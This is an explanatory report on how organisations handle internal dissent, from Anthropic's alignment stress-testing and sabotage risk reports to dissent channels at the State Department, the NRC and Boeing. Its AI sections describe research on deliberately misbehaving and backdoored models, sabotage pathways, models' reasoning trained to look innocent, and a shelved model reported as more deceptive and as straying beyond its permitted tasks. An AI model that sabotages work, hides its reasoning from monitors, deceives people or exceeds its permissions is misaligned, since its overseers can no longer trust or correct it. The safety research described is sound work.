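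Convergence like this doesn't prove the experts became more accurate, since people may just move towards the middle, but the evidence on accuracy is fairly encouraging. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They beat a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to specialists judging an AI model.

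In a Delphi survey, the coordinator usually knows who gave each answer but keeps the names confidential. The coordinator asks everyone for reasons, including the people who agree with the majority. In Anthropic's case, the two people who thought replacement was already possible and the eleven who thought it unlikely would have read each other's reasons before answering again, and either group might have persuaded the other. An outside body could coordinate if staff didn't trust a colleague with their names.

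Delphi often fails to preserve dissent because organizations report only the final consensus. The US Federal Reserve has handled this problem better. In January 2012 it began publishing a chart on which each of its policymakers, up to 19 people, anonymously marks the interest rate they consider appropriate at the end of each of the next few years. In September 2025, the median official expected two more quarter-point cuts by the end of the year. The chart also showed a nearly even split that the median alone would have hidden, with nine of the 19 wanting fewer cuts than that and one wanting rates far lower than anybody else did.

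Leaving off the names gave that last official very little protection. Observers immediately guessed that the mark belonged to Stephen Miran, who had just joined the board and had voted for a larger cut, and Miran soon confirmed it. A junior researcher might be less willing than a senior official to be identified this way. A lab surveying 16 people might have to publish ranges instead of exact figures and keep written comments separate from them, so that colleagues can't work out who gave the unusual answer.

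The Federal Reserve also had less to fear from its chart than a listed company would, because its officials did not own shares whose price might fall when the public learned that they disagreed. A lab could release its figures to everybody at once, as the Federal Reserve did, to avoid giving employees a private advantage in the share market. But if two of its engineers put a high probability on a dangerous capability, investors, regulators and the lawyers in any later case would all read the number. A lab that expects this can drop the question from its next survey, which the Federal Reserve could not easily do with interest rates, or it can commit to a schedule of questions before it knows the answers.

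## Anthropic's internal team for challenging its own safety case

Anthropic employs a small team to explain what is wrong with its safety reasoning, which a survey gives dissenters little room to do. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, set up the Alignment Stress-Testing team in January 2024 with Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid. (Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.) The team's mandate was to attack Anthropic's alignment methods and its ways of testing them. If the company's plans were going to fail, the team had to demonstrate it so that the company would change course.

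Other employees build the safeguards and run the tests that show whether a model has crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. The stress-testers look for flaws in that work and ask whether the tests, and the commitments attached to them, are good enough. Hubinger (2024), in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, described the team as a "second line of defense". Its role became more formal in October 2024, when a new version of the RSP required Anthropic to collect internal feedback before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided what to do with a model.

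The team also does its own research, much of it on models that it has deliberately trained to misbehave. Hubinger sees two uses for these models. If Anthropic has a convincing argument that a very advanced model is safe, the team can check whether the same argument would have wrongly cleared the faulty models. If Anthropic has no such argument, the faulty models are concrete evidence for pausing or taking some other drastic step. The team can therefore produce new evidence, while a devil's advocate usually has to work with the planners' facts.

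### What a safety case is

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write one to show why their system is safe, instead of waiting for an inspector to find a fault. For an AI model, the argument might have three steps, each of which a reviewer can challenge: causing serious damage would take a long and complicated plan, the model fails at most long tasks, and monitoring would catch its clumsier attempts.

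The people who write a safety case usually already believe the system is safe, which can ruin the exercise, and a review team is of little use if its members share that belief. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. The project's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, signed off the work without checking it properly.

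Anthropic calls its own documents "risk reports" because "safety case" could imply that it had shown the risk to be below some fixed level, when it was only trying to describe how much risk there was.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic first tried the full process on Claude Opus 4, to assess the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky wrote the report. Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger reviewed it for the stress-testing team, and METR reviewed it from outside. Anthropic published the report and both reviews on October 28, 2025, with an introduction titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

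The report concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. It made three general claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted across conversations. The report then examined nine ways sabotage might lead to disaster and assessed how far these claims and the company's monitoring protected against each one.

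The internal reviewers accepted the report's conclusion about the level of risk. They had the same information as its authors, including passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and they checked the report's facts and reanalysed many of the results. In a talk called *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, one of the report's authors said the reviewers disagreed with some of the framings but agreed with the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that both reviews questioned the argument and the evidence in places.

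METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) illustrates such doubts. METR argued that the second claim covered complex tasks but not simple reasoning, and that Anthropic was therefore too confident in its behavioural tests and monitoring. METR also thought Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some of the harmful actions it was ruling out. It still agreed that the risk was low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

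METR graded each of its objections. A "significant" issue made one of the claims meaningfully less certain, and a "critical" one would probably have changed the conclusion. An earlier draft of its review had six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version had three significant, nine minor and no critical issues. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues between the two versions. Some issues in the final version were new, so this took more work than the drop in the totals suggests.

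The most useful correction concerned the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. This reasoning is better evidence of what a model is doing if training has not taught the model to make it look innocent. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and moved away from training that creates this pressure in newer models. According to the company, internal miscommunications came to light only because of METR's questions. The stress-testing team had at least as much access as METR, so this is some evidence that colleagues can share a mistaken belief that an outsider thinks to question.

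METR's review was less independent than the separate documents suggest. METR received a draft of the internal review shortly after it started its own, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if neither group had seen the other's work. METR also wanted to check the company's answers to its questions by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

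Agreement on the words "very low" may also hide disagreement about the risk. Someone who puts the chance of contributing to a catastrophe at one in 200 and someone who puts it at one in 20,000 could both accept the phrase. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it understood the nine pathways too poorly to reach a consensus on a precise probability. METR's review describes the risk as "low" in one place and "very low" in another. In 2026, Anthropic treated a move from one to the other as a change in its official view, though the difference had seemed trivial in 2025.

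Anthropic published the report with some disputes still open. Its authors did not endorse every concern in the reviews and thought more time and discussion could have settled some of them, but they preferred to release the work rather than wait for consensus. That decision probably did more for internal dissent than the reviewers' mandate did, because it let readers compare the company's argument with an objection signed by two of its employees.

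None of this could have hurt Anthropic much. Opus 4 had been on sale since May 2025, and the company had already decided it was below the threshold at which the RSP would require such a report. By the time the reviews came out, Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover. The pilot shows that employees can publicly criticize a safety argument when they agree with its conclusion and the product is already on the market.

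### The practice in 2026

The stress-testing team later reviewed Anthropic's 2026 reports. Anthropic had prepared the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 by the model's launch in early February, but planned to publish it shortly afterwards. It showed the team the text it planned to redact and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's outside review again overlapped with the internal one, because METR received a draft of the team's review along with the report. METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second. It told readers to rely on its review of the first version, which assessed Anthropic's original argument.

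Internal review did not prevent the faults in the Risk Report that relied on the survey of 16 staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists a draft internal review among the evidence considered, but still finds that this section of the Risk Report had not adequately supported its conclusion. The internal reviewers either missed the problem, raised it too late, or raised it without effect. These possibilities call for different remedies, and an outsider can't tell which occurred without knowing what the reviewers wrote and when.

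In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Three days later it amended the document to clarify that its staff had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. A second line of defence should catch this kind of overstatement before publication.

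In August, Anthropic raised its official estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The stress-testers may have argued for the change, but Anthropic attributed its increased uncertainty to recently disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded versions of several objections in the August report but left its conclusions unchanged. A reviewer inside the company could likewise have an objection accepted in the text without changing the risk rating.

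### Who receives the objections

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets out the procedure for these reviews. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's experts write a draft, and the company then asks for "comprehensive internal feedback" on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence.

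| Who | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The report, with internal feedback and any available outside feedback | Decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The decision, the report and the internal feedback, normally after approval | Normally no vote on the report, but the Trust can request an outside review |
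| At least 200 employees | The final report without redactions | Raise concerns |
| All staff with regular clearance | The final report with minimal redactions | Raise concerns |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, appoints some of the company's directors. Sending it the internal feedback protects against executives keeping a critical review to themselves. But the Trust normally receives the criticism after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision, so acting on it means asking them to reverse that decision.

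The order changes when Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, which holds that its models add relatively little danger given the models other companies are building anyway. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. The veto is well placed because the argument is close to Anthropic's own case for being at the frontier. Anthropic has to make the full argument, including a comparison with its competitors, only if it decides that the absolute risk from systems like its own across the industry is high. Executives who rate that risk as low have less need of the argument, so their rating affects whether the board and the Trust get to vote.

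The rule about 200 employees is new in version 3.4. Previously, Anthropic was to give the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that some information was both relevant to the risk and too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is a reasonable concern, but 200 people were less than 4 percent of the staff by the time of the public offering, and the RSP does not specify how Anthropic will choose them. Two hundred researchers from many teams would be a useful check, and a much stronger one than 200 managers.

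Anthropic also relies on these employees to notice if the public version leaves out something important. If a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits information that matters to the overall risk, the company must get a full outside review. Employees who have read both versions can point out such an omission, but only the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can make the finding. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review in other cases, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not requested one for the August report.

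The procedure does not mention the stress-testing team by name. Nor does it require anyone to answer the feedback or publish it, as Anthropic did in 2025. It therefore gives reviewers less than a dissent channel would, because they have a right to an audience but not to a reply. (The RSP's separate process for reporting noncompliance covers broken rules, not weak arguments.)

### The safety case and the strategy behind it

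An obvious objection to the stress-testing team is that it examines whether a model is safe enough to use, but not whether Anthropic should be building such models. A perfect review of the Opus 4 report would have established how likely the model was to commit sabotage without considering whether its release pushed Google or OpenAI to move faster.

The team's early research supports the objection to some extent. Its best-known paper showed that ordinary safety training could fail to remove deliberately planted bad behaviour from a model. The result was important, but it fitted Anthropic's plans fairly well because the company was already investing in other methods, such as studying models' internal workings. A result showing that those methods would fail, or that AI systems could not do reliable safety research, would have been harder for the company to accommodate. Hubinger has publicly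 asked what Anthropic should do differently, but added that a bare suggestion to shut down would not be very useful because it was already familiar. That is sensible for a comment thread, but it sets aside the most basic disagreement with the house view.

There are good replies to the objection that the team's remit is too narrow. A narrow remit keeps the team to questions that evidence can settle, so colleagues have to take its conclusions seriously. Technical findings can also undermine a strategy, because Anthropic's case for being at the frontier depends on its ability to make powerful models safe. Proof that its methods would not work would weaken that case more than another essay about the race to build AI. Since 2026, each Risk Report has also had to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which gives internal reviewers a chance to question more than the test results.

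Reviewers respond to the claims and pathways that a report's writers chose, so they may not raise a danger the writers never considered. The team could instead write its own case that the company's plans are dangerous and make the report's writers answer it. That would be closer to dialectical inquiry than to devil's advocacy.

Internal reviewers presumably own shares in Anthropic, as their colleagues do, so they also have a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic bars outside reviewers from having any financial interest in the company because it wants people who are likely to be candid. A finding that the company should stop training frontier models would ruin the value of employees' shares, while a flaw in one model's monitoring probably wouldn't.

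### The CIA's Red Cell

Some organizations do have a unit for questioning strategic assumptions. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, set up the Red Cell immediately after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He wanted a few contrarian analysts to tell senior officials what others were not telling them, even if it made them uncomfortable. The Red Cell writes short speculative papers that sit outside the agency's normal assessments. Micah Zenko, who interviewed its members and readers for the book *Red Team* (2015), describes a small group that analysts join for a limited time before returning to ordinary work. Rotation probably helps keep critics from losing touch with the analysts they criticize, which has been a problem for the permanent critics in Israel's devil's advocate department.

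WikiLeaks published two of the unit's papers in 2010. One asked what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, a question few officials would have put in a routine report. The other warned that European governments could not count on public apathy to keep their troops in Afghanistan, and suggested messages that might win the public over. That paper challenged an assumption about European voters but took the war as given, which shows that even a unit with broad freedom to provoke can end up helping its readers carry out their existing strategy.

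There is little evidence that the Red Cell improves decisions. Zenko's account relies mostly on the recollections of people who wrote or read the papers, and readers who enjoy a provocative memo may still do what they had planned. In October 2002, a year after Tenet created the unit, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Red Cell did not keep the agency from sharing this assumption, the most damaging of the period, though this doesn't prove that the unit failed, since a handful of analysts could not examine everything. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring more alternative analysis across the intelligence agencies, which shows that legislators supported the practice.

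A team modeled on the CIA's Red Cell would also have a harder job at an AI lab. The CIA advises on policies that the president and other officials choose, so the Red Cell's members mostly question strategy set outside the agency. At Anthropic or OpenAI, they would be questioning the executives who fund the team and set their bonuses.

### Delayed and shelved releases

Internal safety work has held up releases at both companies. According to TIME, Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days in February 2025 after a trial suggested the model could help people make biological weapons. The Frontier Red Team, a separate group from the stress-testers, worked through the results, and the company waited until it was satisfied that the release was safe. The model came out on February 24, so the original date was probably around February 14. The delay was short, but companies in this market care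 about being first, and Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3 between those dates.

OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, said the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its revenue stalled over roughly the same two months, and the lack of a new model in October probably contributed. Because the company was preparing to go public at the time, this is the stronger evidence that a safety process can survive commercial pressure.

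In both cases, though, a bad test result stopped the release. Neither account suggests that the leaders wanted to go ahead and then lost an argument to a reviewer. A failed test is much easier to act on than a colleague's doubts, because the person who reports it doesn't have to claim better judgement than the chief executive, and the chief executive can accept it without conceding that the strategy was wrong. Dissent would succeed if a reviewer persuaded the company to delay a model that had passed its tests by making a good argument that the tests were inadequate. No such case appears to be public at either lab. Some may have happened privately, and companies have little reason to announce that they nearly released a model on the basis of a bad argument.

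Staff can also dissent earlier, when the lab is deciding which tests to run and what score should stop a release. If an engineer at OpenAI once insisted on a strict standard for deception, that person may deserve much of the credit for the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, even if nobody had to object in September. But leaders can change a standard when a model gets close to it, as Anthropic did with its entry-level-researcher threshold. The company had reasons, including that the old threshold had become hard to measure. An employee who thought those reasons were poor could not have pointed to a failed test, because the disagreement was about what should count as failing.

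## Formal dissent channels at the State Department, the nuclear regulator and Boeing

An employee who thinks a lab has set the wrong standard for failure has to persuade the people who set it. A dissent channel gives them a formal way to try, but organizations differ in how they handle dissents. The Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent* compares channels at six US federal agencies and distinguishes those that only report a disagreement to senior officials from those that also try to resolve it. Many federal employees called the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation, and there were few public cases in which a dissent had changed a policy or led to serious reconsideration. The State Department mostly delivers a dissenter's message, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigates it. At Boeing, some engineers can refuse to approve a design, a power that dissenters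 at both agencies lack.

### Messages to the secretary of state

The State Department created its Dissent Channel after a disagreement became public. *The State Department Dissent Channel* (Berndt and Holzer) reports that more than 50 Foreign Service officers signed a letter in November 1970 opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and somebody leaked it. President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that the department fire them. The officers kept their jobs, and in February 1971 the department gave staff the right, in writing, to submit dissenting statements.

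Archer Blood, the consul in Dhaka, tested the State Department's new right to dissent in April 1971 by letting staff send a telegram that condemned American silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration kept its policy and recalled Blood. The Open Forum, an association of younger officers in the department, then objected that the department's procedures did not require anyone to act on a dissent. In April 1972 the department made its Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house strategy office, responsible for distributing dissent messages and responding to them.

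Any US citizen employee of the State Department can use its Dissent Channel to disagree about a substantive question of policy. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the department must acknowledge a message within two working days and reply in substance within 30 to 60. The channel is confidential but not anonymous. Under the department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) rules, anyone who retaliates against dissenters or reveals who they are can face discipline. Dissenters still have to defend official policy in public, and the department tells recruits that anyone who can't do so may consider resigning.

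State Department staff sent an average of almost nine dissent messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977, according to Berndt and Holzer. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) reported that the number had fallen to two in 2000. Part of the decline may be harmless, since an inspector general's office opened in 1986 and took over the kind of fraud and waste complaints that some early messages had raised. But diplomats may also have concluded that writing was pointless. Bird's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (1984) reported that dissent cables from the field rarely changed policy.

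Berndt and Holzer disagree with the pessimists, writing that messages have prompted policy reviews, shifted timelines and influenced how leaders thought about a problem years later. Berndt is a department historian and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they have seen far more of the record than outsiders, but they have some reason to think well of the channel. The recent messages they credit with new policies are still classified.

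### The travel ban and the fall of Kabul

On January 27, 2017, President Trump suspended entry to the United States for citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries. Within days, about 1,000 State Department employees signed a dissent message arguing that the order would not make the country safer and would damage its relations abroad. A draft had already leaked. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that the signatories should "either get with the program or they can go".

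Federal courts blocked the order, and the administration replaced it twice. The Supreme Court upheld the third version in June 2018, and President Biden revoked it in January 2021. No public evidence suggests that the message caused any of this. It showed how many diplomats objected, but a text with a thousand signatures is hard to keep confidential. Berndt and Holzer think leaks turn the channel into a political weapon. Senior officials who expect a message to leak will probably treat it as a public protest, even if the diplomats meant it as advice.

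The second case involved only 23 people, all staff members at the US embassy in Kabul. On July 13, 2021, they sent a message warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left at the end of August. They urged the department to speed up the evacuation of Afghans who had worked for the United States. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read it and replied. The Taliban took Kabul on August 15, while the withdrawal was still under way.

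The channel delivered this warning about as well as it can, carrying it from people on the spot to the top of the department within days. The warning's effect is much less clear. The White House announced flights for Afghan visa applicants on July 14, but it had been planning them before the message arrived. Blinken later told Congress, correctly, that the message had not predicted a collapse before the troops left, though it was closer to right than the official timetable.

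The House Foreign Affairs Committee subpoenaed the same message in 2023, and Blinken resisted on the grounds that disclosure would discourage future dissenters. Members eventually read it with the names removed. The committee also questioned the head of the Policy Planning Staff, and committee staff noted at the start that no House rule made such interviews confidential (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Interview of Salman Ahmed*, 2024). The department can punish an official who reveals a dissenter's name, but its promise of confidentiality doesn't bind Congress.

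Ahmed had been trying to revive the channel. In an interview with The Foreign Service Journal (2022), Ahmed called it a "two-way street", meaning that leaders have to weigh dissents, answer them on time and protect their authors. Whether they do so depends heavily on who the leaders are, and the leadership changed in 2025.

That year, staff used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the foreign aid agency. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits their message with prompting congressional inquiries and more scrutiny of the decision. The administration still closed USAID as a separate agency in July 2025, and the State Department laid off more than 1,300 of its own staff the same month. In a *Politico* report relayed by AlterNet, officials described pervasive fear at many posts of voicing even basic policy disagreements. According to the same report, promotions now depend partly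 on whether an official has shown "fidelity" to the administration's goals.

The State Department's internal dissent channel still formally exists, and a department rule on public statements, in a manual chapter revised in January 2026, exempts its messages from review. No count of messages for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether diplomats still use the channel.

### How the nuclear regulator handles a differing opinion

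The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has one procedure for objecting to decisions it is still drafting and another for objecting to decisions it has already made. An employee who helped to write or review a draft document can refuse to concur and have the objection considered before the agency issues the document. The NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* lists this non-concurrence process alongside the Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) programme, which covers established positions.

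The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out what happens to a DPO:

1. An employee or contractor describes the position they disagree with, explains what could go wrong and proposes an alternative.
2. A programme manager checks that the DPO is eligible and may try to settle it informally.
3. A panel, normally of three people, reviews it. The filer can nominate members, and one nominee normally serves. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position.
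4. The panel gives its conclusions to the decision-maker, who does not have to follow them.
5. The decision-maker, normally the head of the office that issued the disputed document, sends the filer a decision with reasons.
6. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners who lead the agency. Contractors can't appeal.

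The NRC's 2023 goals were 135 business days for a decision on a differing professional opinion (DPO) and 77 for an appeal, or about ten months altogether. The rules ban reprisals and direct panels to ignore the filer's qualifications and motives. The NRC does not accept anonymous DPOs, but a manager can submit one for someone who wants their name kept confidential.

This procedure is much more thorough than the State Department's, but the fifth step weakens it. The panel is fairly independent, but the person who decides usually runs the office whose work is in dispute. An appeal goes to someone above that office. The procedure also excludes issues that the commissioners are already reviewing, which often include the agency's largest policy choices.

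Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, took a DPO through the whole process. He filed it in July 2013, arguing that newly studied faults near the plant could shake it harder than its licence allowed for. He wanted the NRC to keep the reactors shut until the operator had shown that they could withstand such shaking. A panel reviewed the argument, and the responsible office rejected it in May 2014. The NRC held that engineers had already analysed the plant against a larger earthquake on another fault, and that this analysis covered the newly studied faults. Peck appealed, arguing that the agency was applying the wrong standard. The executive director turned him down in September 2014, about 14 months after the filing, and the NRC published the case file.

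Peck lost, but he got a panel review, written reasons and a second decision from someone more senior. Outsiders can read both sides and judge the technical argument, which they can't do with most State Department messages. The reactors have run safely since then, but that doesn't show who was right, because the earthquake in question is so rare.

### What NRC staff thought of the process

Differing professional opinions (DPOs) are rare. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) counted 28 since 2004, had decided 24 of them, and concluded that the process was sound. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported less favorable results from a survey of people who had filed formal objections. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter thought the agency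 had passed them over for promotion. Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

The retaliation figures may come from only eight people, since six, five and two answers out of eight would produce exactly those percentages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), which contains an internal study of reprisals, warns against drawing general conclusions from these small surveys. It also describes firmer evidence from the agency's inspector general, who found in 2010 that several people had received lower ratings right after filing a non-concurrence but could not show that the filings were the cause.

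The NRC withheld the survey results for DPO filers, saying the results could identify people. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) published a leaked copy of the withheld page. The percentages suggested that nine people had answered in 2013. Everyone who answered in 2016 said they had suffered a negative consequence, though Lochbaum acknowledged that only one person may have answered that year.

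Surveys of the whole staff are more reliable. In 2015, 77 percent thought it was mostly safe to speak up at the NRC, up from 45 percent in 1998 but not significantly changed since 2009. About 62 percent said they would be willing to use the formal processes. Roughly 15 percent would not, and 82 percent of those feared negative consequences. In a 2000 audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found that staff feared reprisals for using the programme.

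According to the internal study, about a third of staff expected a DPO to harm their careers, but *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) puts the figure at nearly a fifth. About half said they didn't know. If a fifth expected harm, that leaves roughly a third who expected none, so the internal study may have mistakenly reported the favourable answers as unfavourable. On either account, only a minority were confident that a DPO would not harm their careers.

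The reprisal study found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no specific policy on retaliation for differing views. In response, the agency told Congress in 2019 that it was considering ways for staff to report retaliation, and its 2023 rules refer to a policy for handling such claims.

For *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) gathered more than 400 concerns about the two processes from interviews, surveys and written comments. People who had filed objections worried mainly about whether the processes were effective, while the managers who decided the cases worried mainly about how much time they took. Harrison also found wide agreement that the NRC would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. That is a respectable reason to keep them, but it makes their survival weak evidence that they improve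 decisions.

### Faster answers in 2026

In March 2026 the NRC shortened its targets for handling staff dissent. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the target fell from 59 business days to between 11 and 15 for a non-concurrence, and from 135 to between 11 and 21 for a differing professional opinion. Staff use the two processes about ten times a year or less. The agency will assign people to a case full time instead of adding it to their normal work, and will avoid reviewing the same issue twice. Two trial non-concurrences took 7.5 days on average.

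Pressure to speed up came from outside the NRC as well as from its managers. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the agency to keep a differing opinion's effect on schedules in proportion to its importance for safety, and a 2025 executive order ordered broader reform. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) also recommended faster decisions and "off-ramps" for settling disputes before they escalate.

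Some of this should help dissenters, because the position disputed in a DPO is already in force and a filer who is right wants a quick answer. But in a non-concurrence, the agency has not yet issued the document, so the time spent on an objection gives the objector some leverage. Even under the older rules, though, a manager with a "compelling reason" could sign the document before the evaluation was finished. Mike King, the NRC's executive director, said the changes would not make reviews less thorough. But the 2023 rules gave the DPO panel alone 75 business days, and it is hard to see how a complicated engineering dispute could get the same scrutiny in 21.

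The new system also ranks each objection by its safety significance and gives more resources to the more significant ones. This makes sense for an agency with limited staff, but many dissenters disagree with their managers about how significant a risk is. If the screening relies on the official view of the risk, it could largely decide the dispute against the dissenter before the review begins.

In a recent case at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an objection reached the top but did not prevail. Staff proposed changing the test that inspectors use to decide whether a problem at a plant is more than minor, and somebody filed a non-concurrence. In their paper to the commissioners, the staff said they had considered this alternative view. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the commissioners' approval of the change on March 25. In a vote published by the NRC, one commissioner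 supported the change, arguing that the new test would be less subjective and that plants would still have to correct the problems. The commissioner also asked staff to keep information about those problems in public inspection documents. The non-concurrence may have prompted that request, but the commissioner did not give it as a reason in the vote.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of Boeing's own engineers to approve designs on its behalf. They can withhold approval if a design does not meet the rules. In principle, this power makes their dissent stronger than a State Department dissent cable or a differing professional opinion (DPO) at the nuclear regulator, because it can stop the work. But Boeing pays these engineers, and a refusal may delay an aircraft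 that their colleagues have promised to a customer.

In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed the engineers who held this authority. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results in its 2020 report on the aircraft, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Of those who responded, 39 percent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had evidence almost two years before the first crash that many of the people checking its work did not feel free to do so, though the survey does not show that anyone approved an unsafe design because of pressure.

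Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. That gave Boeing a reason to play down the differences from earlier 737s, including new software that could push the nose down automatically. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether a single faulty sensor could make the software misfire, which is what happened in both crashes. The committee also reported several instances in which Boeing engineers authorized to act for the FAA knew of a problem but did not tell the agency.

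Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, raised a different concern. In June 2018 Pierson wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes under schedule pressure, and recommended stopping production. The two met, but Boeing continued production. Pierson's warning was about manufacturing quality, whereas investigators mainly blamed the crashes on the software's design and Boeing's assessment of it. The warning is therefore better evidence of how Boeing treated an objection that would have been expensive to act on than of a missed chance to prevent the crashes.

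In December 2020, Congress prohibited managers from interfering with engineers who act for the FAA and ordered an expert panel to review the system. Boeing reorganized to give these engineers more distance from the managers whose projects they checked. The panel reported in February 2024, after reviewing more than 4,000 pages of company documents and holding over 250 interviews. It found that the reorganization had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. It also found a gap between what senior managers and other employees said about safety culture, and doubted whether Boeing's reporting systems ensured open communication without retaliation.

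Two later disclosures suggest that the problem continued. In April 2024 the engineers' union, SPEEA, described a 2022 dispute in which two engineers with FAA authority insisted that Boeing redo some analysis for its 777 and 787 aircraft. According to the union, a manager objected because of the cost and possible delay, and Boeing did the work only after the FAA backed the engineers. Both then received poor performance evaluations. Boeing said it investigated and found no evidence of retaliation. If the union's account is right, the FAA's support got the analysis redone but didn't protect the engineers from their manager.

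In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency alleged that an engineer with FAA authority had decided a 737 MAX did not comply with the standards, and that a Boeing employee pressed the engineer to approve it anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. Congress had banned such interference well before then.

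Boeing has encouraged more reporting since a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. In April 2024 the company said that submissions to Speak Up, its internal reporting system, were up more than 500 percent from 2023. This could mean that employees trusted the system more, or that the accident had given them more to report. In 2025 the FAA gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its authority to approve designs and let it resume certifying some finished aircraft, a task the agency had taken away after the crashes. The FAA evidently saw enough improvement to return some of this work, though it also lacked the staff to do all of it indefinitely.

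### Who replies, who judges and what pressure does

| | State Department | NRC's DPO programme | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dissent | US citizen employees | Employees and contractors | All employees can report concerns, and engineers with FAA authority can refuse approval |
| Who answers | Policy Planning Staff, for the secretary | Head of the office concerned, then a more senior official on appeal | The company, or the FAA if the issue reaches it |
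| Time allowed | 2 working days to acknowledge, 30 to 60 to reply | 135 business days in 2023, now 11 to 21 | No general deadline made public |
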